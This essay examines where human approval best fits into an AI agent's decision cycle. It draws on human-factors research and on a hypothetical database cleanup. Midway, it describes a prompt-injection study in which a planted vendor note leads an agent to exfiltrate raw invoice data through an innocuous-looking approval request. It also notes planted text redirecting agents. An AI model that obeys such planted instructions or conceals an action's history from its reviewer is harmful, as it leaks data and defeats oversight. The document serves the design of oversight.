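# Where in an AI agent's decision cycle human approval does the most good

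## AI agents, human approval and the four stages of automated work

Human approval of AI agents means that a person signs off on part of what an AI system does before the system goes ahead. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools to search mailboxes, edit files, run commands, change databases and send messages on someone's behalf. An *approval point* is a place in the agent's run where it must wait for a person's yes or no, and the *reviewer* is the person who answers. Reviewers have limited attention, and people who answer many similar requests tend to look at each one less closely, which is called *approval fatigue*. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to choose where in its work human review will prevent the most harm.

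Designers of cockpits and control rooms faced a version of this problem decades before language models existed. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run experiments since the 1970s on what happens to pilots and plant operators when a machine takes over part of their job. They divide automated work into stages, and these stages apply fairly well to AI agents.

### One run of an agent

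A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into operations on other systems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the model infers a step, invokes a tool, observes the result and uses it to infer the next step. Each operation is a *tool call*, which specifies the action and its details, such as which file to read or who should receive a message.

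Approval points are part of the harness, which holds a tool call the model proposes and runs it only if a reviewer approves. A stronger model may propose better calls, but it doesn't change which calls the harness holds or what the reviewer sees.

In a hypothetical case, a mail-order company imported customer records from an older system on 1 March, and the import created duplicates. An employee asks an agent to remove them from the live database, which the shop runs on, and to email the affected customers.

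When all goes well, the agent first calls a tool that lists the tables in the database and another that reads the customer table. It compares names, addresses, dates of birth and email addresses, and it finds 3,100 records that look like second copies of some other record. Of these, 1,200 date from the import or later. The other 1,900 are older, and the company wants to keep them because many belong to people with separate private and business accounts. The agent saves its list of suspects in a working table and draws up a plan: back up the customer table, delete the 1,200 new copies, check the count, email the customers. Then it carries out the plan call by call. The deletion is one command in SQL, the standard language for databases:

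```
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM suspected_duplicates)
  AND created >= '2026-03-01';
```

The last line is the date filter, which protects the 1,900 older records. The database reports 1,200 deleted rows, the agent sends the emails, and the employee gets a short message saying the job is complete.

### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes that a machine can take over four kinds of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The duplicates run contains all four, and each can go wrong differently.

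Information acquisition means collecting and filtering data, which the agent does here through the calls that list and read tables. Suppose the agent reads a reporting copy of the customer table, last refreshed three weeks ago, instead of the live one. Nothing in the copy looks odd, but since the refresh some customers have moved and staff have merged some of the records by hand.

Information analysis combines the data into an assessment, in this case the list of suspected duplicates. If the agent matches on surname and address alone, it lists Maria and Marta Keller, a mother and daughter who share a house, as one customer with two records.

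Action selection is the choice of what to do. A plan that deletes first and backs up afterwards has the same result as a good plan if nothing else is wrong, but otherwise the backup includes the damage.

In the action implementation stage, the agent carries out the action. Here, it issues the delete command without its last line, and the database removes 3,100 records instead of 1,200. The plan may have stated the date correctly; the error occurs when the agent turns the plan into a command.

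How much the machine does within a stage is a separate matter, and for that the usual reference is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and set out ten levels of sharing work between person and computer. Their original table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which goes roughly like this:

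1. The machine gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The machine offers a complete set of options.
3. The machine narrows the options to a few.
4. The machine suggests one option.
5. The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The machine gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The machine acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
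8. The machine acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The machine acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The machine decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

An approval point is level 5, which means the agent does not act until the reviewer approves. At level 6, the agent goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, so it can act while the reviewer is away.

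Builders of ordinary business automations make much the same distinctions. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public templates for the automation platform n8n, distinguishes workflows where the model only drafts or summarizes text, workflows that require approval before any outside effect, and workflows where the model's output leads directly to an outside action. Drafting an email for someone else to send is about level 4, sending it after a person approves is level 5, and sending it without asking is level 7 or above.

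The ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting. Parasuraman and colleagues extended the idea of levels to all four stages, so that a system has a profile and not a single number. A hospital can let software make the diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to a physician, or have a physician make the diagnosis and let software pick the treatment. Many agents read, analyse and plan with nobody watching and drop to level 5 only when they are about to change something. (Nobody should lean too hard on the exact numbers. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.)

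Researchers sum up such profiles as a *degree of automation*, which rises as automation reaches later stages and as the level within a stage goes up. The scale can rank two systems only if one is at least as automated as the other at every stage. If the company can have only one sign-off in the duplicates run, a person could approve the list of duplicates and let the agent do the rest, or the agent could find and plan by itself and a person could approve the delete command. Neither arrangement is more automated than the other, so the choice depends on what a person can catch at each point.

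### How people do alongside automation

Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging a design first by how it affects human performance, and then by other criteria, such as how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its decisions are. Human performance has several parts, and a design can improve one while worsening another.

*Routine performance* is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works correctly. *Return-to-manual performance* is how well the person does the task alone after the automation fails. In the duplicates case, routine performance would be how quickly and accurately the employee and the agent clean the table on a normal day. Return-to-manual performance would be how well the employee finishes the job by hand if the agent crashes after 700 deletions. Experimenters measure both because automation that improves the first can worsen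 the second, especially when it extends to the later stages.

Neither measure captures the *detection rate* of human approval, which is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that a reviewer refuses. When the agent proposes to delete Marta Keller, it is running normally and nobody has taken over from it, but its proposal is wrong. The detection rate means little without the share of sound proposals that the same reviewer approves, since a person who refuses everything has a perfect detection rate.

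*Situation awareness* is a person's knowledge of the current state of the system, what that state means and what will happen next. In the duplicates run, a reviewer with situation awareness knows that no backup exists yet, that a deletion would therefore be final, and that the next call is a deletion. A reviewer who has just opened a phone notification probably doesn't know any of this.

*Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. Someone shows the first form by confirming that the Kellers are one person because the list has them under "duplicates", and the second by never wondering how old the table is because the agent raised no warning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points to a reason why language models might make this bias worse than older decision aids did, which is that their advice comes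 with fluent explanations that make it more credible. This mechanism is plausible, but its effect on reviewers of agents has not yet been measured.

*Complacency* means monitoring a machine too little because it has worked well so far. It differs from the related problem of automation bias, which concerns what a person does with the machine's output, but in practice a reviewer who no longer opens the list will also approve the Kellers. Approval fatigue can produce the same inattention even in someone who doesn't trust the machine, because it comes from the number of requests.

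Researchers use the term *management by consent* for systems in which a machine proposes each action and acts only if a person agrees. This is level 5 applied to actions, and aviation used it long before AI agents did. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios to find out how the type of conflict, time pressure and display design affect people's ability to make informed decisions about what the machine proposes. Decisions need to be informed because a reviewer who approves an SQL command without understanding it meets the requirements of level 5 but doesn't protect anyone.

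### Five places to ask for approval

Agents in production already stop for people in various ways. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common patterns. The agent may pause before every potentially consequential action. It may act first and present the result for inspection before committing it. Or it may run freely until some risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. These patterns differ in timing. The four stages add what the reviewer is looking at, and together they give five possible approval points in the duplicates run:

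- Task and permissions, at the start. The reviewer sees the request and a list of what the agent may read, change and send.
- Findings. The reviewer sees the suspected duplicates before the agent plans anything.
- Plan. The reviewer sees the intended steps in order.
- Each action. The reviewer sees one tool call at a time, just before it runs.
- Finished result, before release. The reviewer sees the cleaned table and the unsent emails.

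A person can approve the finished result only if releasing it is a separate step, so the agent has to work on a copy of the database and leave the emails as drafts. If the agent has already changed the live table and sent the emails, a reviewer at the end can find the damage but not prevent it.

| Approval point | Stale table | Relatives taken for duplicates | Deletion before backup | Missing date filter |
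|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and permissions | Lies ahead; a rule on permitted sources can prevent it | Lies ahead | Lies ahead; a rule requiring a backup can prevent it | Lies ahead; a cap on deleted rows can stop it |
| Findings | Visible if the display gives the source and its date | Visible if the display shows whole records | Lies ahead | Lies ahead |
| Plan | Visible only if the plan names its source | Hidden behind a count | Visible | Lies ahead |
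| Each action | Visible when the agent asks to read, hidden when it asks to delete | Hidden | Visible only as a step that has not happened | Visible in the full command or in a row count |
| Finished result | Visible on comparison with the live table | Visible in a sample of the deleted records | Visible, and harmless if the agent worked on a copy | Visible as a wrong total |

Errors in this table are easy to see for only a short time. The list shows two first names and two dates of birth for the Kellers, so a reviewer can easily tell them apart. One step later, they are only part of the phrase "delete 1,200 duplicates", and the delete command includes them only through a reference to another table. A reviewer could read every character of that command, find no mistake and still approve deleting a real customer.

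The first row differs from the others because there is nothing to detect at the start, so a permission works by ruling errors out. An employee who knows roughly how many duplicates the import made can cap deletions at 1,500 rows, which stops the command that lacks the date filter without anyone having to read SQL. Some agents offer users a coarse form of this choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes agents whose users can specify, before submitting a request, which actions will need approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". None of these settings lets a user allow deletion only after a backup and only up to 1,500 rows.

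The last row has the advantage that every error leaves a trace in the finished result, but the reviewer has to notice the trace and then work back to its cause. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. When the result was wrong, participants mostly went through the history from the beginning to find where the error had started. Seven of the eight disliked having their only check at the end, and one complained that the agent had spent all its time on something far from what the participant had wanted. There was also a complaint about having to check every step, from a participant who would rather do the job without the agent.

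There is experimental evidence that a request to approve a single action hides what came before it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The action is forbidden because of the attachment's history, which the approval prompt doesn't show.

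The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each on requests of this sort, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays. People approved 55% of the harmful requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 43% when they saw the exact details of the call. Approvals fell to 33% when the display added the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, and to 24% when it arranged those same facts around the consequence of the pending action. The last difference could be due to chance, because the interval around it includes zero. The overall fall is large, but the median decision took 39 seconds with the full log, compared with 16 with the short description, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 92% with the short description to 86% with the consequence display. Real reviewers also rarely see such a high proportion of harmful requests,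 so these percentages won't carry over to an office.

What the table above calls "hidden" therefore depends partly on what the reviewer is shown. The delete request could include ten sample pairs from the list, the date of the source table and the time of the last backup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs to judge an action: a summary of the agent's behaviour, the relevant file or the exact changes to it, the intended change of state, the observed change of state, and the evidence that ties the action to the objective. If the request showed the intended change (1,200 rows deleted) next to the result of a trial run (3,100 rows deleted), the missing filter would be hard to overlook. Showing more at one approval point can partly replace a second approval point, but it slows the decision.

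### Where the model fits agents badly

Agents go through the four stages repeatedly, though the model suggests a single pass. In the loop that Zhu and Cai describe, each turn includes something like all four. Even to read the customer table, the agent has to choose which table to read and then issue a call, so acquisition itself involves a little selection and implementation. The order can also reverse. Halfway through the deletions, the agent may find that some of the suspects have open orders, go back to the analysis and revise its list. The reviewer's approval of the findings then applies only to the old list.

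Applying the stages to the whole task rather than to each call helps. "The findings" are then whatever the deletion is based on, however many loops it took to produce them. Tying an approval to exact content also helps, so that a revised list needs new approval. Hossain and colleagues build this rule into their design for single actions, where the software checks again if the details of a call change after the review.

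Reading is a harder problem, because guarding only what an agent changes doesn't make it safe to let the agent read freely. Acquiring information was harmless in most of the systems that human-factors researchers studied, but the planted note in the invoice example did its damage by being read. Agents take in instructions and data through the same channel, as Michael and Roesner point out, so a sentence typed into a customer's "notes" field can redirect the rest of the duplicates run. An agent that doesn't run on the company's own machines also discloses what it reads by sending it to its provider's servers. Of the 21 research designs for agent permissions that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one deals with that. Even in the run where all goes well, the analysis wrote its working table of suspects to the live database.

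It is also unclear who should decide which calls need approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. Some products already let a model decide. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The software had marked the call as not requiring approval, and the user could not turn this behaviour off. A draft is a mild case, but the employee in the duplicates example might wrongly assume that "Needs approval" guarantees a question before every write.

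If the customer table holds data that must not leave the company, a request to approve the findings comes too late, because the agent has already read the table. The employee has to decide whether the agent can read the table when setting permissions at the start, or require approval for the read call itself.

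## What happens when automation goes from informing people to choosing for them

An agent can give the employee at the mail-order company a list of suspected duplicates and let the employee decide what to do about them. If it also proposes a deletion, it has chosen what to do, and the employee only has to agree. Human-factors experiments have compared arrangements like these.

Christopher Wickens, who co-developed the four-stage model, describes the usual result in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021) as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls": the more a machine does, the more it helps when it works and the more it hurts when it doesn't. The main statistical evidence comes from a meta-analysis that he and three colleagues published in 2014. It found that the harm sets in when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. This finding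 seems directly relevant to where to place an approval point, but it rests on far less data than its size suggests.

### Eighteen experiments in one analysis

The four researchers searched for experiments from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18. The tasks included air traffic control, flying drones and managing faults in simulated plants. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions instead, first by degree of automation, with unaided work at the bottom, and then by how well people did. Two conditions tied on performance unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them.

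Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, here the ranking of support systems by degree of automation and the ranking by how well people do with them. An experiment with three systems has three pairs to compare. If people do better with the more automated system in every pair, tau is +1, and if they do worse in every pair, it is −1. If they do better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or +.33.

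Ties need a correction. Suppose people do better with C than with A or B, but A and B don't differ significantly. Two pairs agree with the order of automation, none disagree, and one is a tie. The usual formula then divides by the square root of 3 × 2, because three pairs differ in automation and two differ in performance:

τ = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) ≈ +.82

The researchers calculated a tau for each experiment and each measure, and averaged them.

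| Measure | Experiments | Found the expected effect | Found little or no relation | Found the opposite | Overall tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance (expected to rise) | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance (expected to fall) | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −.34 |
| Workload as people rated it (expected to fall) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness (expected to fall) | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −.29 |

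The gain in routine performance is well supported. Twelve of 16 experiments found it, and an average this high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The evidence for the losses is weaker. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction, and got p-values of .03 for return-to-manual performance and just under .05 for situation awareness. Two-tailed tests would double those values, putting both above the usual threshold of .05. Wickens himself calls the effect on awareness weak and adds that the correlation between automation and awareness doesn't prove causation.

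Tau also doesn't measure the size of a difference. In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference gives +1 or −1, whether people were two seconds slower or crashed. A real effect counts as zero in the average if the experiment was too small to detect it, and the researchers think they may have underestimated some trends for this reason. Every experiment counts equally in the average, however many people took part.

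With those reservations, the trade-off looks real, at least for the students who took part in most of these experiments. Whether it holds for experienced operators is disputed, partly because of experiments in nuclear-plant simulators. The researchers concluded that no degree of automation brings benefits without drawbacks. Some earlier work had recommended "medium" automation as a way to get the benefits of both low and high automation, but they doubted that such a simple rule could be right.

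### The boundary between analysis and choice

After the main analysis, the researchers looked for conditions that make the trade-off worse. They picked out six experiments in which the degree of automation crossed from supporting information analysis to supporting action selection. In these six, the average tau for routine performance was +.68, compared with +.51 overall. For return-to-manual performance, it was −.90, compared with −.34.

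A correlation of −.90 is very large for research on human behaviour. The researchers concluded that a critical boundary lies between analysis and action selection. They advised keeping people involved to some extent in choosing and carrying out actions if manual takeover is a serious concern.

But only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. The −.90 comes from averaging their taus, −.82 and −1, which gives about −.91. Both experiments used the same simulated machine in the same Berlin laboratory, and most of the same researchers worked on both.

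For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm went off, the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and send the right repair order. During the 60-second repair, the student had to keep the affected system within its limits by hand.

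One group of 14 did everything unaided. The other three groups each had an aid that displayed a diagnosis whenever a fault occurred:

- The analysis aid stopped at the diagnosis, so the student had to plan and carry out the response.
- The selection aid also listed the actions to take, and the student carried them out.
- The implementation aid listed the same actions and carried them out itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan.

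The implementation aid therefore had an approval point. It is level 5 on the ten-level scale.

The session had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aids in the middle three. All three aids helped while their advice was correct. Students diagnosed between 81% and 87% of faults correctly in the first block. With an aid, they then got nearly all of them right, while the unaided group reached 91%.

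The implementation aid helped the most. Students using it sent the right repair order after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 for both other aids. Oxygen was out of range for 103 seconds with the implementation aid, 143 with the analysis aid and 138 with the selection aid. The selection aid was hardly better than the analysis aid on either measure, so in this experiment even the routine benefits came with the move from selection to implementation.

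In the last block, the students worked without the aids. Those who had used the analysis aid or the selection aid kept the system within its limits better than they had at the start, probably because they had practised. Those who had used the implementation aid, which had left them no chance to practise steering the system by hand, did slightly worse than at the start. This difference is significant only when the other two groups are combined, and Manzey and colleagues call the signs of it weak. It also appeared in only one of three measures. All the aided groups still diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster.

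Here one condition did worse than the other two, which tied, the reverse of the pattern in the worked example. Tau is −.82, and it would be the same if the students in that condition had lost control of the capsule altogether. More importantly, the two conditions that tied were the analysis aid and the selection aid, which are on either side of the supposed boundary. The experiment detected no drop in performance from analysis to selection.

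In the other experiment, 32 students used either the analysis aid or the implementation aid, once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. Students with the implementation aid had considerably more trouble returning to manual control at night than by day, but students with the analysis aid did not. Nobody had a selection aid, so the experiment can't show whether the trouble starts with selection or with implementation. With only two aids, tau could only be −1, 0 or +1.

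If these two experiments support any boundary for taking over by hand, it lies between recommending an action and carrying it out, one stage later than the boundary the researchers named. A coding agent that suggests commands for a programmer to type would be on the safe side of it, but one that carries them out when the programmer clicks "Run" would not, even though a person approves every command in both cases.

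### A machine that stops and a machine that is wrong

Return-to-manual performance measures how well people do a task themselves after the automation stops working. An employee whose agent crashes knows that something has gone wrong, but when the agent proposes to delete Marta Keller's record, it is still running, so the employee gets no such warning.

These failures require different things of a person, who could be good at handling one and bad at the other. Taking over requires the skill to do the work and knowledge of where it stands. Refusing wrong advice requires independent evidence, a reason to check it, and enough attention to notice the conflict. An employee who writes SQL every day might be able to finish the deletion but still wrongly approve the Kellers, while a colleague who can't write SQL might catch the error because they know both women.

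Approval points exist mainly to catch wrong proposals, but the meta-analysis provides little evidence on this because it had no separate measure for wrong advice. When an experiment counted people who followed bad recommendations, the meta-analysis treated those errors as a sign of poor situation awareness and combined them with other indicators, such as questionnaires. Two of the experiments with the most relevant evidence on wrong advice didn't contribute to the awareness figure. The meta-analysis used only their results on routine work and workload.

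Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or tail, and the right response depends on which it is. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was but left the response to them, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes, so pilots could compare the display with what they felt.

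Correct information helped pilots with either display. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than pilots with no aid, and the command display hurt performance more than the status display. Wrong information also did more harm in unfamiliar icing conditions. Many of the pilots who made errors had followed the display even though the shaking contradicted it.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe the larger project to build such a warning system and report how often the aircraft stalled, meaning that the wings or tail lost lift. Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. With accurate information the rate fell to 18%, and with inaccurate information it rose to 89%. These figures combine the two displays, so we can't tell from them how much worse the command display was.

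These results show how much harm wrong advice can do. The aid was right 70% of the time. If the stall rates held across all encounters, pilots with an aid would have stalled in about 39% of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one. This estimate is rough because pilots would probably check a more reliable aid less.

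Bragg and colleagues accept that a command display may be worth the risk of a wrong recommendation when a pilot has to respond to a stall at once. They favour the status display when there is more time or when the wrong response would be disastrous. Most agent work, including removing duplicates, allows more time.

The other experiment, by Rovira and colleagues, used a simulated military command task and is summarized by Manzey and colleagues. An aid either organized the information or supported the decision at one of three levels. Wrong advice made people's decisions less accurate, especially when the aid recommended a single best option. This gives some support for a boundary between informing and choosing, but it concerns wrong advice, not the breakdowns behind the −.90.

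The Berlin students didn't follow this pattern. Near the end of the fourth block, the aid gave each of them a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Six of 14 students with the analysis aid followed it, as did seven of 14 with the selection aid and five of 14 with the implementation aid. In the unaided group, only one of 14 got the same fault wrong. All three aids clearly made students worse at this fault, but how much the aid did after the diagnosis made no significant difference. The sleep experiment found no difference between its two aids either. (It did find that tired people were more careful: one of 16 followed the wrong diagnosis at night, compared with seven of 16 by day.)

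The two results may not conflict. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference, so the Berlin experiment may have missed one. The error was also in a different place in each study. All three of the Berlin aids displayed the same wrong diagnosis, and students could check it against the same readings, so adding a recommended repair didn't hide anything. Pilots with a status display still had to work out a response from the location of the ice, and may have noticed while doing so that the aircraft wasn't behaving as the display implied. A command display let them skip that step, and a stall leaves little time to reconsider. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it holds, a recommendation does the most harm when it saves people the thinking that would have exposed the error.

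Perhaps the most worrying result of the Berlin experiment concerns what students looked at before they answered. They had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers could tell who had checked the diagnosis. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened them all and still followed the aid, which the readings contradicted. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

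In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the implementation aid and stopped the simulation as soon as they responded to a wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted the diagnosis, five of them after making all the necessary checks. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the flow had been far too low.

A record that a reviewer opened the list of duplicates and scrolled to the end is therefore poor evidence that they checked it. Divided attention probably makes this worse. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. The Berlin students had two such tasks, entering a carbon dioxide value every minute and clicking an icon whenever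 it appeared. The employee who approves deletions between phone calls has to divide their attention in much the same way.

Sometimes a person has to notice and step in after a machine has begun to carry out its mistake. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) studied this with 36 people who moved a simulated robotic arm towards a target and around hazards. Some steered using only camera views. Others had an orange line that showed how far they were from the right path, or an autopilot that followed the line for them.

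Wickens describes a failure that came after several hours of practice and six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong, the path led into a table, and the warning for nearby hazards failed. The autopilot had given the best results until then but gave the worst on that trial, while people who steered along the line themselves did only slightly worse than people who had no automation. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer a medium stage of automation.

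The people with the orange line had information and steered for themselves, while the autopilot both chose the path and steered. Like the sleep experiment, this comparison leaves out the cases in between, where a machine picks the path and a person approves it or carries it out. Most approval points for agents fall among those cases.

### Choosing an action and approving one

The meta-analysis explains its boundary with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they produce them than when they only read them. Wickens puts it as "if you don't act, you can't remember". Someone who chooses an action has to think about the state of the system and what the action will do to it, and remembers both. If a machine makes the choice, the person can skip that thinking and knows less when the machine fails.

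This explanation makes sense for the duplicates run. An employee who decides to make a backup before deleting anything will probably know an hour later whether one exists, while an employee who clicked "Approve" on a plan that began with a backup may not. But the explanation came after the results, and the meta-analysis didn't test it.

It also fits the Berlin experiment badly. Students with the selection aid didn't have to choose their actions, because the aid listed them, and yet they were as good at taking over as the students who had made their own choices. They had kept on carrying out the actions. For that kind of failure, practice at the controls seems to matter more than having chosen. (It may be different for work in which the hard part is deciding and the action itself is a single command.)

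If the explanation is right and people stay aware of a system because they make its decisions, approving a machine's decisions may not have the same effect, because a reviewer who approves a plan isn't producing anything. Several of the experiments included an approval step, so they provide some evidence on this.

Students with the implementation aid had to confirm every diagnosis and plan, and they were the group whose manual control didn't improve. They also confirmed sooner than the other groups sent repair orders, although every group saw the same diagnosis. For the most complicated faults, they did less of the checking, mostly skipping tests that required operating the system.

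Manzey and colleagues point to a similar result in a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, who studied people making plans with automated advice. When the advice stopped, people took longer to decide than they had before. The slowdown was greatest in the group with a "consensual" system, which resembled the Berlin implementation aid, so asking people for consent hadn't kept them ready to take over.

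An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues suggests the opposite. Using almost the same life-support task, it compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People with the veto system had less control than a reviewer whose approval is required, because silence counted as agreement. Yet when the aid failed completely, they did better by hand than people who had received only recommendations. They had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses while it was working.

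The reason could be timing. The veto system always waited for a fixed time before it acted, so nobody could finish sooner by agreeing quickly. The Berlin implementation aid acted as soon as a student confirmed. Most approval prompts for agents also work this way, which gives a reviewer who wants the job done a reason to click. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the groups in the Lorenz experiment worked under different time pressure and improved a lot with practice. It supports testing a minimum waiting time for irreversible actions, but not yet requiring one.

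Better displays may offset some of the weaknesses of having people approve decisions instead of making them. Wickens reports an experiment in which 48 people who had worked in air traffic control could accept or reject an aid's recommended manoeuvres for keeping aircraft apart. After a period of reliable advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Controllers normally see traffic from above, which makes altitudes hard to judge, so half of the participants also had a side view that showed altitude. Those with the side view prevented far more conflicts the first time the aid was wrong, answered questions about aircraft positions better, and did slightly better at routine work.

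The controllers with the side view had no more say in choosing manoeuvres than the others, but they could see what the recommended manoeuvre would lead to, and many rejected it. So a person who only approves proposals can still catch many bad ones if the display shows the facts that make them wrong. The meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays across its 18 experiments, but so few experiments could easily have missed one. The controllers' results also agree with what Hossain and colleagues found for AI agents, where volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when the display included earlier steps and consequences.

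How much the loss of manual skill matters depends on which failure the company is worried about. If the agent crashes halfway through, the employee may never need to finish the deletion by hand, because restoring the backup and starting the agent again is easier. The lost skill then matters little, and an approval point only has to catch wrong proposals. But if the employee would have to step in, for example because half of the customers have received an email about a change that didn't happen, approving the agent's plans all year is unlikely to have prepared them much.

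None of these studies directly compared approval at different points in the decision cycle. Experiments on the degree of automation vary how much the machine does, which also changes the person's task. The Berlin implementation aid used a single confirmation for both the diagnosis and the plan, so its results can't separate the effect of approving a finding from that of approving an action. In Olson and Sarter's consent study, airline pilots responded to actions the machine proposed, but no comparison group approved the machine's assessment instead.

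The meta-analysis can't make up for this, because none of its 18 experiments compared a system that does more at an early stage with one that does more at a late stage. A direct test would have one person approve the list of duplicates and another approve the delete command. Both would have the same agent, errors and amount of time, and the researchers would count how many real customers were still in the database afterward.

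## Whether the laboratory findings hold for experts and for AI agents

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear plants, doubt that results from students apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they note that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included anyone other than students. One of the four found that routine performance improved with more automation, two found no significant difference, and one found that it got worse. These results are weak evidence either for or against the trade-off, because one of the experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition.

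### Licensed crews in a simulated nuclear plant

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant it controls. The crews took part in 2002, in a study of computerised procedures that was not designed to test the trade-off.

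A procedure in a nuclear plant is a written sequence of steps and checks, usually on paper, and software can take over some or all of it. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes an engineering standard with three types of system. The simplest displays the text on a screen, the next also reads plant data and checks whether a step's conditions are met, and the most capable can issue control commands.

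Eight crews of three people worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing help from a procedure system. They began each scenario with a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the plant. Over about 30 minutes, they opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that every relief valve shut afterwards. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close a block valve connected to it. Later, a fault elsewhere, such as a leak or a pump trip, triggered the relief system again, and then an automatic reactor shutdown triggered it once more. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve before the plant lost too much coolant.

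Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the result in the meta-analysis. Workload didn't fall, and the crews handled the stuck valve about equally well and quickly in all four conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying the trade-off to complex work.

### Five objections and the replies

Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, answered with Angelina Sebok in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They agree that the lack of experiments with real operators is an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis, but they raise five objections to the nuclear experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) without softening their conclusions, and the argument was still going in 2024.

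The main objection is that a valve in the plant stuck while the procedure system went on working. A test of the trade-off would have required the system to disappear or make mistakes, such as suggesting a wrong step. If a system helps people manage faults and doesn't itself fail, it may well help them more when it does more. The duplicates run would be a poor test for the same reason if the database server lost a disk while the agent was working perfectly.

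Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the valve also stopped the automation. The next step of the procedure required conditions that the stuck valve prevented, so the system couldn't continue. That seems a reasonable example of automation reaching its limits, but it isn't an example of automation giving wrong advice. Even if the experiment fully refuted the trade-off for automation that stops, we would learn little from it about whether experts approve bad recommendations.

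An experiment by Taylor and others in 2018, which Fernandes and colleagues summarize, is closer to what the critics wanted because the procedure system did fail. In some cases it wrongly evaluated a step or lost the operators' place, and in others it shut down completely. Operators always double-checked the steps, whatever the system indicated, and still missed some of its wrong indications. When the system stopped keeping track of their place, some had trouble remembering which step they had reached. So operators can rely too much on such a system, but the summary includes no comparison between degrees of automation.

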